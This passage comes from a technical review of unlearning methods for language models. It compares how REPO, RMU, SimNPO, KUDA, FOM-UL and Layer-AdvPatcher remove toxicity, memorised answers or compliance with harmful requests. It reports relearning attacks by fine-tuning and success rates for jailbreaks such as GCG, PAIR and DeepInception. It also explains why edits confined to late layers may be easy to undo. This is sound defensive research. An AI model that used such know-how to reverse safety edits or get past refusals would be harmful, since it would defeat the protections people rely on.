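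A drawback of cancellation is that REPO does not directly lower the probability of the first word on which the answers differ. The model predicts both "cut" and "not" from the state at "should", where the classifier provides no net gradient. The retain loss covers the model's whole prediction at that position, so it also holds the probability of "cut" at its original value. REPO acts directly only after the model has written "cut", when it pushes the new state towards those of harmless text, whereas gradient ascent lowers the probability of "cut" itself. If the first differing word is an insult, REPO can make it less likely only through weights that the model also uses at other positions.

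Common words after that point are not protected in this way. The state at "the" in "cut the alarm wire" encodes the words before it, so the classifier can recognise the state as harmful and the model will change it. As with a token mask, gradients from these later states reach the computations at "You" and "should".

### Fooling one classifier

Information can remain in a network's vectors even when the classifier used to remove it performs at chance. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) used gradient reversal to hide the race of a tweet's author from a small network that predicted sentiment. During training, the classifier that predicted race fell to 49.0% accuracy, where chance is 50%. A new classifier with the same design, trained on the finished network's vectors, reached 56.0%, compared with 64.5% without gradient reversal. Using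 larger classifiers or several at once during training removed more of the information, but not all of it.

Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues have not proven their claim that REPO removes decodable features, because they tested its behaviour and did not train a new classifier on its final states. On GPT-2 Small, they tried both a linear and a two-layer classifier in REPO. The linear version scored 0.136 for toxicity on the toxic half of the pair dataset and 0.240 on RealToxicityPrompts, a set of 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic language. That is about as toxic as NPO, which scored 0.139 and 0.24. The two-layer version scored 0.102 and 0.191, so REPO's lead over NPO depends on the second layer. This difference also suggests that some of the toxicity lay in features that a linear probe would miss.

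### Toxicity before and after relearning

The experiments covered GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Medium and Gemma 2B, none of which had safety training. The Perspective API, an automated service that estimates how likely readers are to find a text toxic, scored the output. On the toxic half of the pair dataset, GPT-2 Small's score fell from 0.28 to 0.096 after REPO, 0.139 after NPO, 0.151 after DPO and 0.153 after RMU. On RealToxicityPrompts, the score after REPO was 0.21.

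The classifier comparison gives slightly different scores for REPO on the same model, apparently from another run. The scores differ by about 0.02 on RealToxicityPrompts, so REPO's 0.03 lead over NPO there is small. Its lead on the pair dataset is clearer.

REPO also preserved the model's general abilities. Perplexity on harmless text barely changed. On toxic continuations, it rose from 18 to 71 after REPO and to 2,080 after RMU, and the RMU-trained model often replied to toxic prompts with gibberish. Gemma's MMLU accuracy was 41.8% before REPO and 42.2% after.

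For the main relearning test, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues fine-tuned each model for three epochs on ten toxic examples and averaged the results over three runs. The table gives toxicity before and after this attack. CB is Circuit Breakers, another method that acts on hidden states.

| Test | Original model | REPO | DPO | NPO | RMU | CB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium, pair dataset | 0.281 | 0.116 to 0.169 | 0.144 to 0.200 | 0.143 to 0.202 | 0.215 to 0.253 | 0.120 to 0.438 |
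| GPT-2 Medium, RealToxicityPrompts | 0.513 | 0.206 to 0.294 | 0.224 to 0.357 | 0.230 to 0.377 | 0.363 to 0.463 | 0.332 to 0.678 |
| Gemma 2B, pair dataset | 0.208 | 0.083 to 0.108 | 0.146 to 0.169 | 0.247 to 0.255 | 0.206 to 0.329 | 0.160 to 0.161 |
| Gemma 2B, RealToxicityPrompts | 0.486 | 0.215 to 0.257 | 0.244 to 0.304 | 0.439 to 0.461 | 0.356 to 0.579 | 0.412 to 0.402 |

REPO had the lowest toxicity after every attack, but also before the attacks. On the pair dataset, its toxicity rose by nearly the same amount as DPO's. Its advantage is clearer when the rise is measured as a share of the toxicity that unlearning had removed. On GPT-2 Medium, the attack restored 32% of that toxicity on the pair dataset and 29% on RealToxicityPrompts, compared with 41% and 46% for DPO.

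The Gemma comparison is less reliable. NPO had hardly reduced toxicity on that model, so the attack had little toxicity to restore. On both test sets, the paper also gives DPO the same scores after fine-tuning on toxic text as after fine-tuning on harmless text, which looks like a copying error.

Fine-tuning on harmless text barely affected REPO. In two further attacks, which left the weights unchanged, REPO again had the lowest toxicity on both models. One of these results was very close, as REPO scored 0.308 and DPO scored 0.315 on GPT-2 Medium.

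The attack on REPO trained for three epochs on ten examples, which allows at most 30 weight updates. RepNoise was tested against attacks that used at least 1,000 examples on a much larger model. REPO's results therefore do not show that a final-layer loss would withstand the attacks for which layer-wise ascent seemed to matter.

REPO's training settings may also explain part of its lead. Its learning rate was two to ten times those of DPO and NPO, and REPO moved the weights much further from their original values. Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues cite evidence that larger weight changes make relearning harder. But RMU did worse than REPO with a learning rate at least as high, so a high learning rate is not enough to produce REPO's results. Comparing REPO with DPO at the same distance from the original weights would separate the effect of the loss from that of the learning rate.

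### Classifying single tokens or averaged segments

To test whether token-level classification matters, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues averaged the hidden states over short, non-overlapping segments before passing them to the classifier. In a segment of $m$ tokens with mean state $\bar h$, the classifier's gradient at each token is

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{class}}}{\partial h_t} = \frac{1}{m}\frac{\partial L_{\text{class}}}{\partial \bar h}$$

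Every token in the segment receives the same push, including insults and commas. The pushes on shared tokens also no longer cancel reliably. If "You should cut" and "You should not" each form a segment, their means differ, and a linear classifier's gradients on "should" cancel only if its values of $q$ for the two segments add up to 1.

With segments, the changes to the hidden states spread over many tokens instead of staying near the toxic ones. The formula predicts this for the direct gradient, but the evidence is a pair of maps for one prompt. The paper reports that averaging also worsened the tradeoff between removing toxicity and preserving ability, but gives no scores. The ablation is therefore better evidence that token-level classification localises the changes than that it makes REPO robust.

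Finer granularity may not suit every method. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026), which trains models with rewards, found that rewards computed over several tokens worked better than rewards for single tokens or whole sequences.

### Which layers and tokens changed

The maps show one minus the cosine similarity between the original and the unlearned model's hidden states, for each layer of GPT-2 Small and each token of one toxic example. REPO's largest changes were in the later layers, almost entirely at the toxic tokens. DPO and NPO made smaller changes over more tokens and layers. Circuit Breakers changed whole layers, and RMU's changes were scattered.

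These comparisons between methods rest on that one example. They fit the cancellation argument, because the state at a toxic word predicts what follows it. The neighbouring states, including the one that predicts the toxic word, changed little. Averaging the maps over many prompts would show whether the pattern is general.

The abstract of the conference version of *REPO* contains the phrase "deep, localized edits". "Deep" here means close to the output, whereas Rosati and colleagues use "depth" to mean removal at every layer, and REPO's maps provide no evidence of that. Measurements of the weights, which do not depend on a prompt, agree with the maps. REPO changed the later blocks more than the earlier ones, as did DPO and NPO, but REPO's changes were larger. This concentration of changes in the later blocks matches the first premise of the argument for a layer-wise loss. REPO's better resistance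 to relearning is harder to reconcile with the argument's conclusion, although the relearning attack was mild.

Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues also measured changes to neurons across all the toxic prompts, ranking the neurons by how closely their value vectors aligned with a toxicity direction. All three methods they compared changed the most and least aligned neurons more than those in between, and REPO changed the most aligned ones much more than DPO or NPO did. The data may partly explain this, because the toxic text was generated by steering with a probe for such a direction.

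These neurons do not necessarily account for the drop in toxicity. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) set the most toxic neurons in four untreated models to their post-DPO activations. This reproduced only 2.5% to 24% of DPO's effect, and most of the rest came from small shifts across many other neurons. REPO would need the same test to show how much of its effect comes from these neurons.

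REPO also left the value vectors largely intact, changing them only slightly more than DPO did. Lee, Bai and colleagues found that DPO left these vectors almost unchanged and concluded that it bypasses the model's ability to write toxic text instead of removing it. By that standard, REPO looks more like a stronger bypass than erasure, even though its changes are harder to reverse.

REPO shows that a loss at one layer can greatly reduce toxicity, although the single-layer versions in Atil and colleagues' ablation did not. Their probes were fixed and read only the last token, while REPO's classifier keeps learning and reads every token. Atil and colleagues also used several layers so that toxicity suppressed at one layer would not re-emerge in a later one. REPO applies its loss after the last block, so there is no later layer where this could happen.

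REPO's classifier can attach to any block, but Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues did not test other positions. *Multi-layer Domain Adaptation for Deep Convolutional Networks* (2019) attached a classifier with gradient reversal at each level of an image network. An experiment could test whether losses at earlier layers add any resistance by applying the same design to REPO, keeping the total weight of the forget loss constant, and using an attack of at least 1,000 examples.

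## Which layers' weights have to change

REPO computes its loss after the last block but lets training change weights at every depth. Freezing layers lets an experimenter vary which weights change while keeping the loss in the same place. If only layer 9 of a 32-layer model can change, a loss at the output can affect the model only through that layer's weights. Layer 9 still receives the same hidden states as before, and layers 10 to 32 would still give the original answer if they received the original state.

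RMU is harder to test this way because it computes its loss on the hidden states of a layer that it also trains. Moving RMU from layer 2 to layer 30 therefore changes both where the loss is computed and which weights are updated. With an output loss such as SimNPO's, the loss is computed at the output whichever layer is trained, so only the trainable weights differ.

### Early, middle and late layers in seven languages

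Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu (2026), in *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models*, looked for a layer at which unlearning in a few languages would carry over to others. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on multiple-choice questions from MMLU in seven languages. The forget set had 203 high-school chemistry questions per language, and the retain set had about 2,000 questions on history and law. Unlearning used only the English, Spanish and Portuguese versions. The tests reused the questions from fine-tuning, so the target was largely memorised answers.

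The table shows what happened when RMU changed a single layer. The figures are averages over languages, in per cent. The last two columns give the probability of the correct answer under the logit lens.

| Layer changed | Chemistry accuracy | History and law: three training languages | History and law: four other languages | Lens: chemistry | Lens: history and law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 6.1 | 2.3 | 1.3 | 22.0 | 22.9 |
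| None (fine-tuned model) | 74.9 | 69.3 | 51.5 | 27.7 | 31.2 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 47.3 | 2.8 | 0.8 | 20.7 |
| 4 | 1.1 | 61.7 | 31.8 | 0.9 | 29.4 |
| 9 | 1.3 | 65.3 | 46.8 | 1.1 | 31.0 |
| 16 | 0.0 | 67.3 | 49.8 | 1.6 | 31.1 |
| 30 | 74.0 | 69.3 | 51.5 | 27.7 | 31.2 |

Layers 9 and 16 gave the best results. Layer 30 left the chemistry answers in place, and layer 2 removed them but badly damaged everything else. With layer 2, accuracy on history and law fell from 58% to 1% in German and from 62% to 0% in Italian. Li and colleagues conclude that early layers hold basic language abilities. But the damage was far worse in languages missing from the retain set, so a retain set in all seven languages might have prevented much of it.

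Guessing among the four options would score about 25%, so a lack of knowledge alone would not explain accuracy near zero. The model scored only 6% before fine-tuning, which suggests that the test counts replies in the wrong format as errors. Unlearning may therefore have stopped the model from giving a valid answer to chemistry questions, in addition to whatever knowledge it removed.

The logit-lens figures have a similar problem. Fine-tuning raised accuracy on chemistry by 69 points but the lens reading by only 6. Unlearning then reduced the reading to about 1%, far below its level of 22% before fine-tuning. If unlearning had only removed what fine-tuning taught the model, the reading should have returned to about 22%.

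Li and colleagues cite the readings as evidence that the knowledge is gone from intermediate states, and propose layer 9 as one place to take them. But these figures cannot come from layer 9. Training only layer 16 leaves the states at layer 9 unchanged, yet it lowered the English chemistry reading from 29.39% to 2.41%. Training only layer 30 also raised the reading slightly, to 29.42%. The readings must therefore include layers close to the output, where a low probability adds little to the fact that the model no longer gives the answer.

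### The same comparison with a loss at the output

Li and colleagues also ran SimNPO with one trainable layer, and a version of SLUG, which takes a single large gradient step on one layer's attention matrices. Both use gradients of an output loss. Each cell gives chemistry accuracy, then accuracy on history and law, averaged over all seven languages. The fine-tuned model scored 74.9 and 59.1.

| Layer changed | SimNPO | SLUG |
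|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.7 / 55.3 | – |
| 3 | 0.6 / 60.4 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| 9 | 0.0 / 58.6 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| 18 | 4.0 / 57.7 | 41.9 / 35.7 |
| 20 | – | 35.4 / 31.4 |
| 30 | 68.9 / 58.1 | 75.0 / 59.7 |

SimNPO does not cause the collapse at early layers. Changing layer 3 removed the chemistry answers about as well as changing layer 9 and preserved slightly more of the rest. The damage from RMU at layer 2 therefore came from disturbing hidden states there, not simply from editing early weights. Changing layer 9 with SimNPO raised Spanish accuracy on history and law from 66% to 75%. This suggests that training included the retain questions, although the printed SimNPO loss has no retain term.

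SLUG shows that an edit's effect depends heavily on the layer's depth. The same step size destroyed the model at layers 3 and 9, partly damaged it at layers 18 and 20, and had almost no effect at layer 30. A change at layer 3 passes through 29 more layers, each of which can amplify it, while a change at layer 30 passes through two. This alone could make early edits look more effective, regardless of where the model stores the chemistry answers. At layer 20, SLUG removed 53% of the accuracy on chemistry and 47% on everything else, so it was hardly selective.

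Depth may also explain the failures at layer 30. Li and colleagues chose their settings at the middle layer and used them at every depth. They report that other learning rates, retain weights and training lengths did not help at layer 30, but give no figures. In principle, a late layer can suppress an answer by itself, and the argument for layer-wise losses depends on this.

Their method, MUTE, selects the layer before unlearning by comparing languages. One measure, centred kernel alignment, is high when the questions have the same pattern of similarities to one another in every language. The other is

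$$\text{LRDS} = \overline{\cos}(\text{same language}) - \overline{\cos}(\text{different languages})$$

where both averages cover pairs of questions with different content. It is near zero when hidden states do not cluster by language. MUTE accepts layers with above-average alignment and an LRDS below a multiple of its minimum, which in Llama gives layers 8 to 23. For RMU and SimNPO it takes the earliest layer near peak alignment, layer 9. For SLUG the stated rule is the deepest accepted layer, which would be 23, but the experiments used 20.

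The other two models fit the rule poorly. In Qwen-2.5-7B, MUTE accepted layers 19 to 24 and chose 19, where RMU lowered chemistry accuracy from 42.6% to 15.8%. Layer 12, outside the accepted range, lowered it to 1.6% and left accuracy on history and law at 11.7%, compared with 13.3% at layer 19. Layer 23, the "deep" layer that failed in this model, was inside the range. In BLOOM-7b1, the chosen layer 5 removed all the chemistry answers, but layer 15, also in the range, preserved less than layer 2 did. Before unlearning, BLOOM scored only 14% on chemistry and 8% on history and law, so these differences are small.

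Training only one layer may not be why MUTE worked. The comparison with full training used gradient ascent, which left 1% on chemistry and 20% on history and law. At a lower learning rate, it left 56% on chemistry and 62% on history and law. RMU at layer 9 reached 1% and 55%, but it differs from gradient ascent in both its loss and its trainable weights. SimNPO with every layer trainable would have been a fairer baseline.

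### Feed-forward blocks chosen by causal effect

Choosing a layer still leaves the choice of weights inside it. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *KUDA*, change only feed-forward blocks, on the view that these store facts while attention gathers context for all kinds of text. They find the blocks by causal tracing, which takes three runs. The model first completes a factual prompt normally. It then processes the prompt with noise added to the token embeddings, which lowers the probability of the right answer. Finally it repeats the noisy run with one block's original output restored at one position. The causal effect of the block at layer $l$ is

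$$\text{CE}^{(l)} = \overline{p_{\text{restored}}^{(l)} - p_{\text{noisy}}}$$

averaged over prompts and positions. If noise lowers the answer's probability to 0.05 and restoring one block raises it to 0.25, the effect is 0.20.

KUDA lists the layers with the highest causal effects, then looks for a window of neighbouring layers in which a majority are on the list, starting from the middle of the list and moving deeper. Suppose the top seven are layers 3, 4, 5, 9, 13, 14 and 15, and the window holds three layers. The middle candidate is 9, but layers 8 to 10 include only one top layer. The next candidate is 13, and KUDA selects layers 12 to 14 because two of them are top layers. It doesn't consider layers 3 to 5, although all three are in the top seven, because Fang and colleagues found that the first layers of the high-effect zone mostly handle generic features. They also found the zone's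 last layers unsuitable, so a high causal effect was not enough to make a layer suitable for editing.

Tracing takes a lot of compute, so they run it once per model on 1,000 factual statements. They justify this by showing that the effects are distributed similarly across layers for different datasets. The rule would then select the same layers for Harry Potter and for biological weapons. It locates where a model recalls facts in general, so the losses have to separate the forget set from the retain set.

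Training changes only the last matrix of each selected feed-forward block. The forget loss, computed at the last selected layer, is

$$L_{\text{forget}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{x_f}\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(1-\cos(h, h_{\text{orig}}))\big)$$

The method turns the hidden state away from its original direction. The loss is bounded because a cosine cannot fall below $-1$. A squared-distance term keeps the hidden states of retained text close to their original values.

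Restricting the direction of the weight changes further protects the retain set. If a matrix receives the input $k$ from retained text and training adds $\Delta W$ to it, the output changes by $\Delta W k$. KUDA collects many of these inputs, finds the directions in which they have almost no component, and projects the gradient onto those directions. Suppose retained text always produces the input $(1, 0)$ and a forget example produces $(0.8, 0.6)$. An update that acts only on the second coordinate does not change the matrix's output for retained text, but it can act only on the 0.6 component of the forget input. This component shrinks as the two inputs become more similar, so KUDA also allows directions in which retained inputs have a small component.

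On MUSE, Fang and colleagues report these scores, where the first column for each task measures word-for-word recall of forgotten text:

| Method | Books: text | Books: forget questions | Books: retain questions | News: text | News: forget questions | News: retain questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 99.6 | 58.8 | 67.0 | 58.4 | 63.4 | 55.0 |
| Retrained model | 14.4 | 28.9 | 74.4 | 20.8 | 33.3 | 54.7 |
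| NPO | 20.1 | 27.7 | 44.8 | 7.6 | 54.6 | 41.3 |
| SimNPO | 0.0 | 3.2 | 49.6 | 13.2 | 47.8 | 40.7 |
| RMU | 7.0 | 30.9 | 58.4 | 18.1 | 32.3 | 39.0 |
| KUDA | 0.1 | 26.7 | 62.0 | 8.7 | 0.3 | 53.1 |

KUDA preserved more utility than the other methods in the table, especially on news. The paper's introduction gives the loss of utility on MUSE as 3.1%, but these scores imply 3.4% on news and 7.5% on books. On news, KUDA also went well past the goal of matching the retrained model, which still answered a third of the forget questions from other knowledge, while the KUDA model answered almost none. RMU also trains only a few layers, but it uses a different loss and no projection, so comparing it with KUDA does not isolate the effect of choosing layers by causal tracing.

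KUDA is in some tension with Hong and colleagues' findings. It trains the matrix that holds the value vectors, but Hong and colleagues found that undoing ordinary unlearning's changes to those vectors restored almost nothing, so unrestricted training must have had its effect through other weights. KUDA forces the change into a matrix that training would otherwise hardly have used, which may make the result quite different from ordinary unlearning even at the same layers. Fang and colleagues also report a check that supports their decision to leave the attention weights unchanged. SLUG's poor results with attention matrices support the same choice, but its single large step could explain them.

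### Layers chosen by comparing two gradients

Ranjan, Kotevska and Polyzou (2026), in *Forgetting Only What Matters*, use a rule that depends on the target. Their method, FOM-UL, scores each layer's weights $\theta_l$ by

$$\text{Sig}(l) = \frac{\|\nabla_{\theta_l} L_f\|}{\|\nabla_{\theta_l} L_r\| + \varepsilon}$$

where $L_f$ and $L_r$ are the cross-entropies on forget and retain text, and $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. A high score means that a small change to the layer can alter the forget loss a lot and the retain loss only a little. FOM-UL computes the scores once, trains the top layers, and adds the next-ranked layer whenever forgetting falls short. Its objective combines gradient ascent on the forget set, a second term that pushes predictions on forget prompts away from the original model's, and ordinary training on the retain set.

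The ratio compares only the lengths of the gradients. A layer with forget gradient $(2, 0)$ and retain gradient $(0, 1)$ scores about 2, and a small ascent step along $(2, 0)$ leaves the retain loss unchanged. Another layer with gradients $(2, 0)$ and $(0.5, 0)$ scores about 4, but the same step raises the retain loss. FOM-UL would select the second layer even though it is the only one with a gradient conflict, which the inner product of the two gradients would detect.

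In the main ablation, Ranjan and colleagues varied which of Llama-3.2-1B's 16 layers were trainable and kept the loss at the output. Scores from 0 to 10 measure how much of the forgotten text the model reproduces and how well it answers retained questions.

| Trainable layers | Forgotten text | Retained answers |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 5.80 | 2.90 |
| One late layer | 2.35 | 2.85 |
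| Two late layers | 1.90 | 2.89 |
| Four, middle to late | 1.42 | 2.91 |
| Eight, mostly middle to late | 1.30 | 2.90 |
| Twelve, at all depths | 1.28 | 2.80 |
| The four earliest | 4.80 | 2.05 |
| Chosen by the full method | 1.24 | 2.90 |

The two groups of four layers are the most useful comparison because they are the same size. Changing early layers removed little and did the most harm, while changing one late layer was enough to produce most of the forgetting. This is the opposite of the SimNPO result in Llama-3.1-8B, where layer 3 worked well and layer 30 hardly worked at all.

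There are reasons to be cautious about this paper's numbers, however. It reports the same four scores for the original Llama-3.2-1B on TOFU, a privacy benchmark, news articles and Harry Potter books, and even the spread over three runs is identical. Each method's average is also the same for the news articles as for the books. Different texts are very unlikely to produce such agreement. In another ablation, training on the retain set alone lowered the forgotten-text score from 5.80 to 2.28, so most of the measured forgetting did not require a forget loss. The paper also gives 7 million trainable weights for FOM-UL on Llama-2-7B, but a single attention matrix in that model has about 17 million.

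Ranjan and colleagues offer a reason to concentrate changes in fewer layers that does not depend on where content is stored. Developers often quantise a model, rounding its weights to a coarse grid to save memory. On a grid with steps of 0.1, a weight that moves from 0.30 to 0.34 rounds back to 0.30, which undoes the unlearning of that weight. Training fewer layers tends to require larger changes, which are more likely to survive rounding. They found that 5.6% of FOM-UL's edited weights moved by at least half a step of 4-bit rounding, compared with 0.7% for gradient ascent on the full model. Even so, 4-bit rounding raised FOM-UL's forgotten-text score from 1.24 to 2.44. SURE, a rival method that changes selected modules, scored 2.42 after rounding.

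### Layers that agree to harmful requests

For behaviour, the counterpart of a stored fact might be the tendency to start an answer with "Sure" or "Absolutely". Ouyang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-Level Self-Exposure and Patch*, give each layer a score by adding up the logit-lens probabilities of such words and averaging over harmful prompts:

$$S(l) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\sum_{v \in A} p^{(l)}(v \mid x_j)$$

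Here $A$ is a hand-made list of affirmative words. Layer-AdvPatcher fine-tunes the highest-scoring layer to comply with harmful requests. It then randomly drops about 10% of each prompt's tokens and uses that model to generate more harmful answers. Next, it returns to the original model and applies gradient ascent to these answers. Only the highest-scoring layer and its neighbours can change. A second term trains the model to give random harmless replies to the same prompts, and a KL term preserves its behaviour on normal text.

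Ouyang and colleagues did not fully follow this rule when they chose which layers to edit. In Mistral-7B, the score peaked at layer 28, counting from zero, and they edited layers 29 and 30. In Llama-2-7B-chat, the high scores were at layers 21 to 24, but they edited layers 30 and 31, a gap too large to be explained by a difference in numbering.

They tested the models on two sets of harmful prompts and three kinds of jailbreak, which are prompts built to get around refusals. A language model rated the harmfulness of replies from 1 to 5. Each cell shows the change from the undefended model to the edited one:

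| Test | Mistral: harmfulness | Mistral: attack success | Llama-2: harmfulness | Llama-2: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 3.14 to 2.43 | 5.8% to 7.7% | 1.00 to 1.00 | 0.0% to 0.0% |
| HEX-PHI | 3.00 to 2.59 | 17.2% to 23.8% | 1.18 to 1.17 | 0.7% to 1.4% |
| GCG | 3.88 to 3.22 | 41.4% to 58.7% | 2.00 to 1.82 | 14.4% to 13.5% |
| PAIR | 4.42 to 3.65 | 62.5% to 75.0% | 1.95 to 1.75 | 38.6% to 34.1% |
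| DeepInception | 4.22 to 4.26 | 100% to 98% | 3.10 to 3.26 | 62% to 70% |

On Mistral, Layer-AdvPatcher lowered the harmfulness rating on four of the five tests but raised the attack success rate on the same four. This could happen if the success rate counts any reply without a standard refusal, since a vague or broken answer would then count as a successful attack. Ordinary unlearning changed Mistral's harmfulness ratings by at most 0.08, so Layer-AdvPatcher had a larger effect, although its extra training data may be responsible. Asking the model to check its own replies lowered the ratings much more on all five tests, without changing the weights.

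### Why finding content does not show where to edit

Layer-AdvPatcher scores layers with the logit lens, which works best on late layers, so the score will tend to select those layers whether or not they caused the model to agree. Suppose layers 12, 14 and 17 raise the logit of "wire" by 2, 3 and 1. At layer 20 the total is 6 and the word is easy to find, but layer 20 has contributed nothing. Changing its weights can remove the word only by making the layer add $-6$, which is suppression. Changing layer 14 could stop it from adding its 3, but would leave the 3 from layers 12 and 17.

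Causal tracing comes closer to finding the source of a fact, but it tests whether restoring a block's output helps a corrupted run recover that fact. Other blocks may supply the same fact, in which case changing this one is not enough. A layer that contributes a great deal to one fact may also contribute as much to many others, so editing a less important layer could do less harm.

Conversely, an edit can work at a layer that does not hold the content. SimNPO removed chemistry answers from a 32-layer model by changing only layer 3, where few researchers would expect to find chemistry knowledge. Every later layer depends on layer 3's output, so a small change there can prevent the model from reaching an answer stored in one of them. TULIP applies its loss at the point where an answer forms, which likewise changes the layers before that point.

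These considerations explain some of the disagreement between the studies. FOM-UL and the multilingual SimNPO runs both compute the loss at the output, so the position of the loss cannot explain their conflicting results. Model size may be part of the explanation, since one late layer is a sixteenth of the smaller network and a thirty-second of the larger one. FOM-UL also keeps adding layers until it reaches its forgetting target, and its two unbounded terms may change a late layer's weights more than SimNPO does. Given the duplicated scores, an error in the FOM-UL results is also possible.

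Whether the target is knowledge or behaviour also matters, but this distinction does not fully explain the results. If behaviours need a loss at more depths than facts do, they may also need weight changes at more depths. Layer-AdvPatcher's weak results with two late layers are consistent with this, but REPO reduced toxicity mostly through later blocks.

The criterion for success probably matters more. The multilingual study counts an edit as successful if the model no longer gives the answer. Each edit changes only one layer's weights, so an attacker who can fine-tune the model has only that change to undo or work around. The study did not test how long this would take. FOM-UL's tests of rounding and adversarial prompts are harder to pass, but they do not retrain the model either. RepNoise was tested against harmful fine-tuning, and its defence failed when the earliest layers could not change.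 This is consistent with the success of late edits elsewhere, because a late edit can be enough to stop a model from giving an answer that it would soon relearn with fine-tuning.
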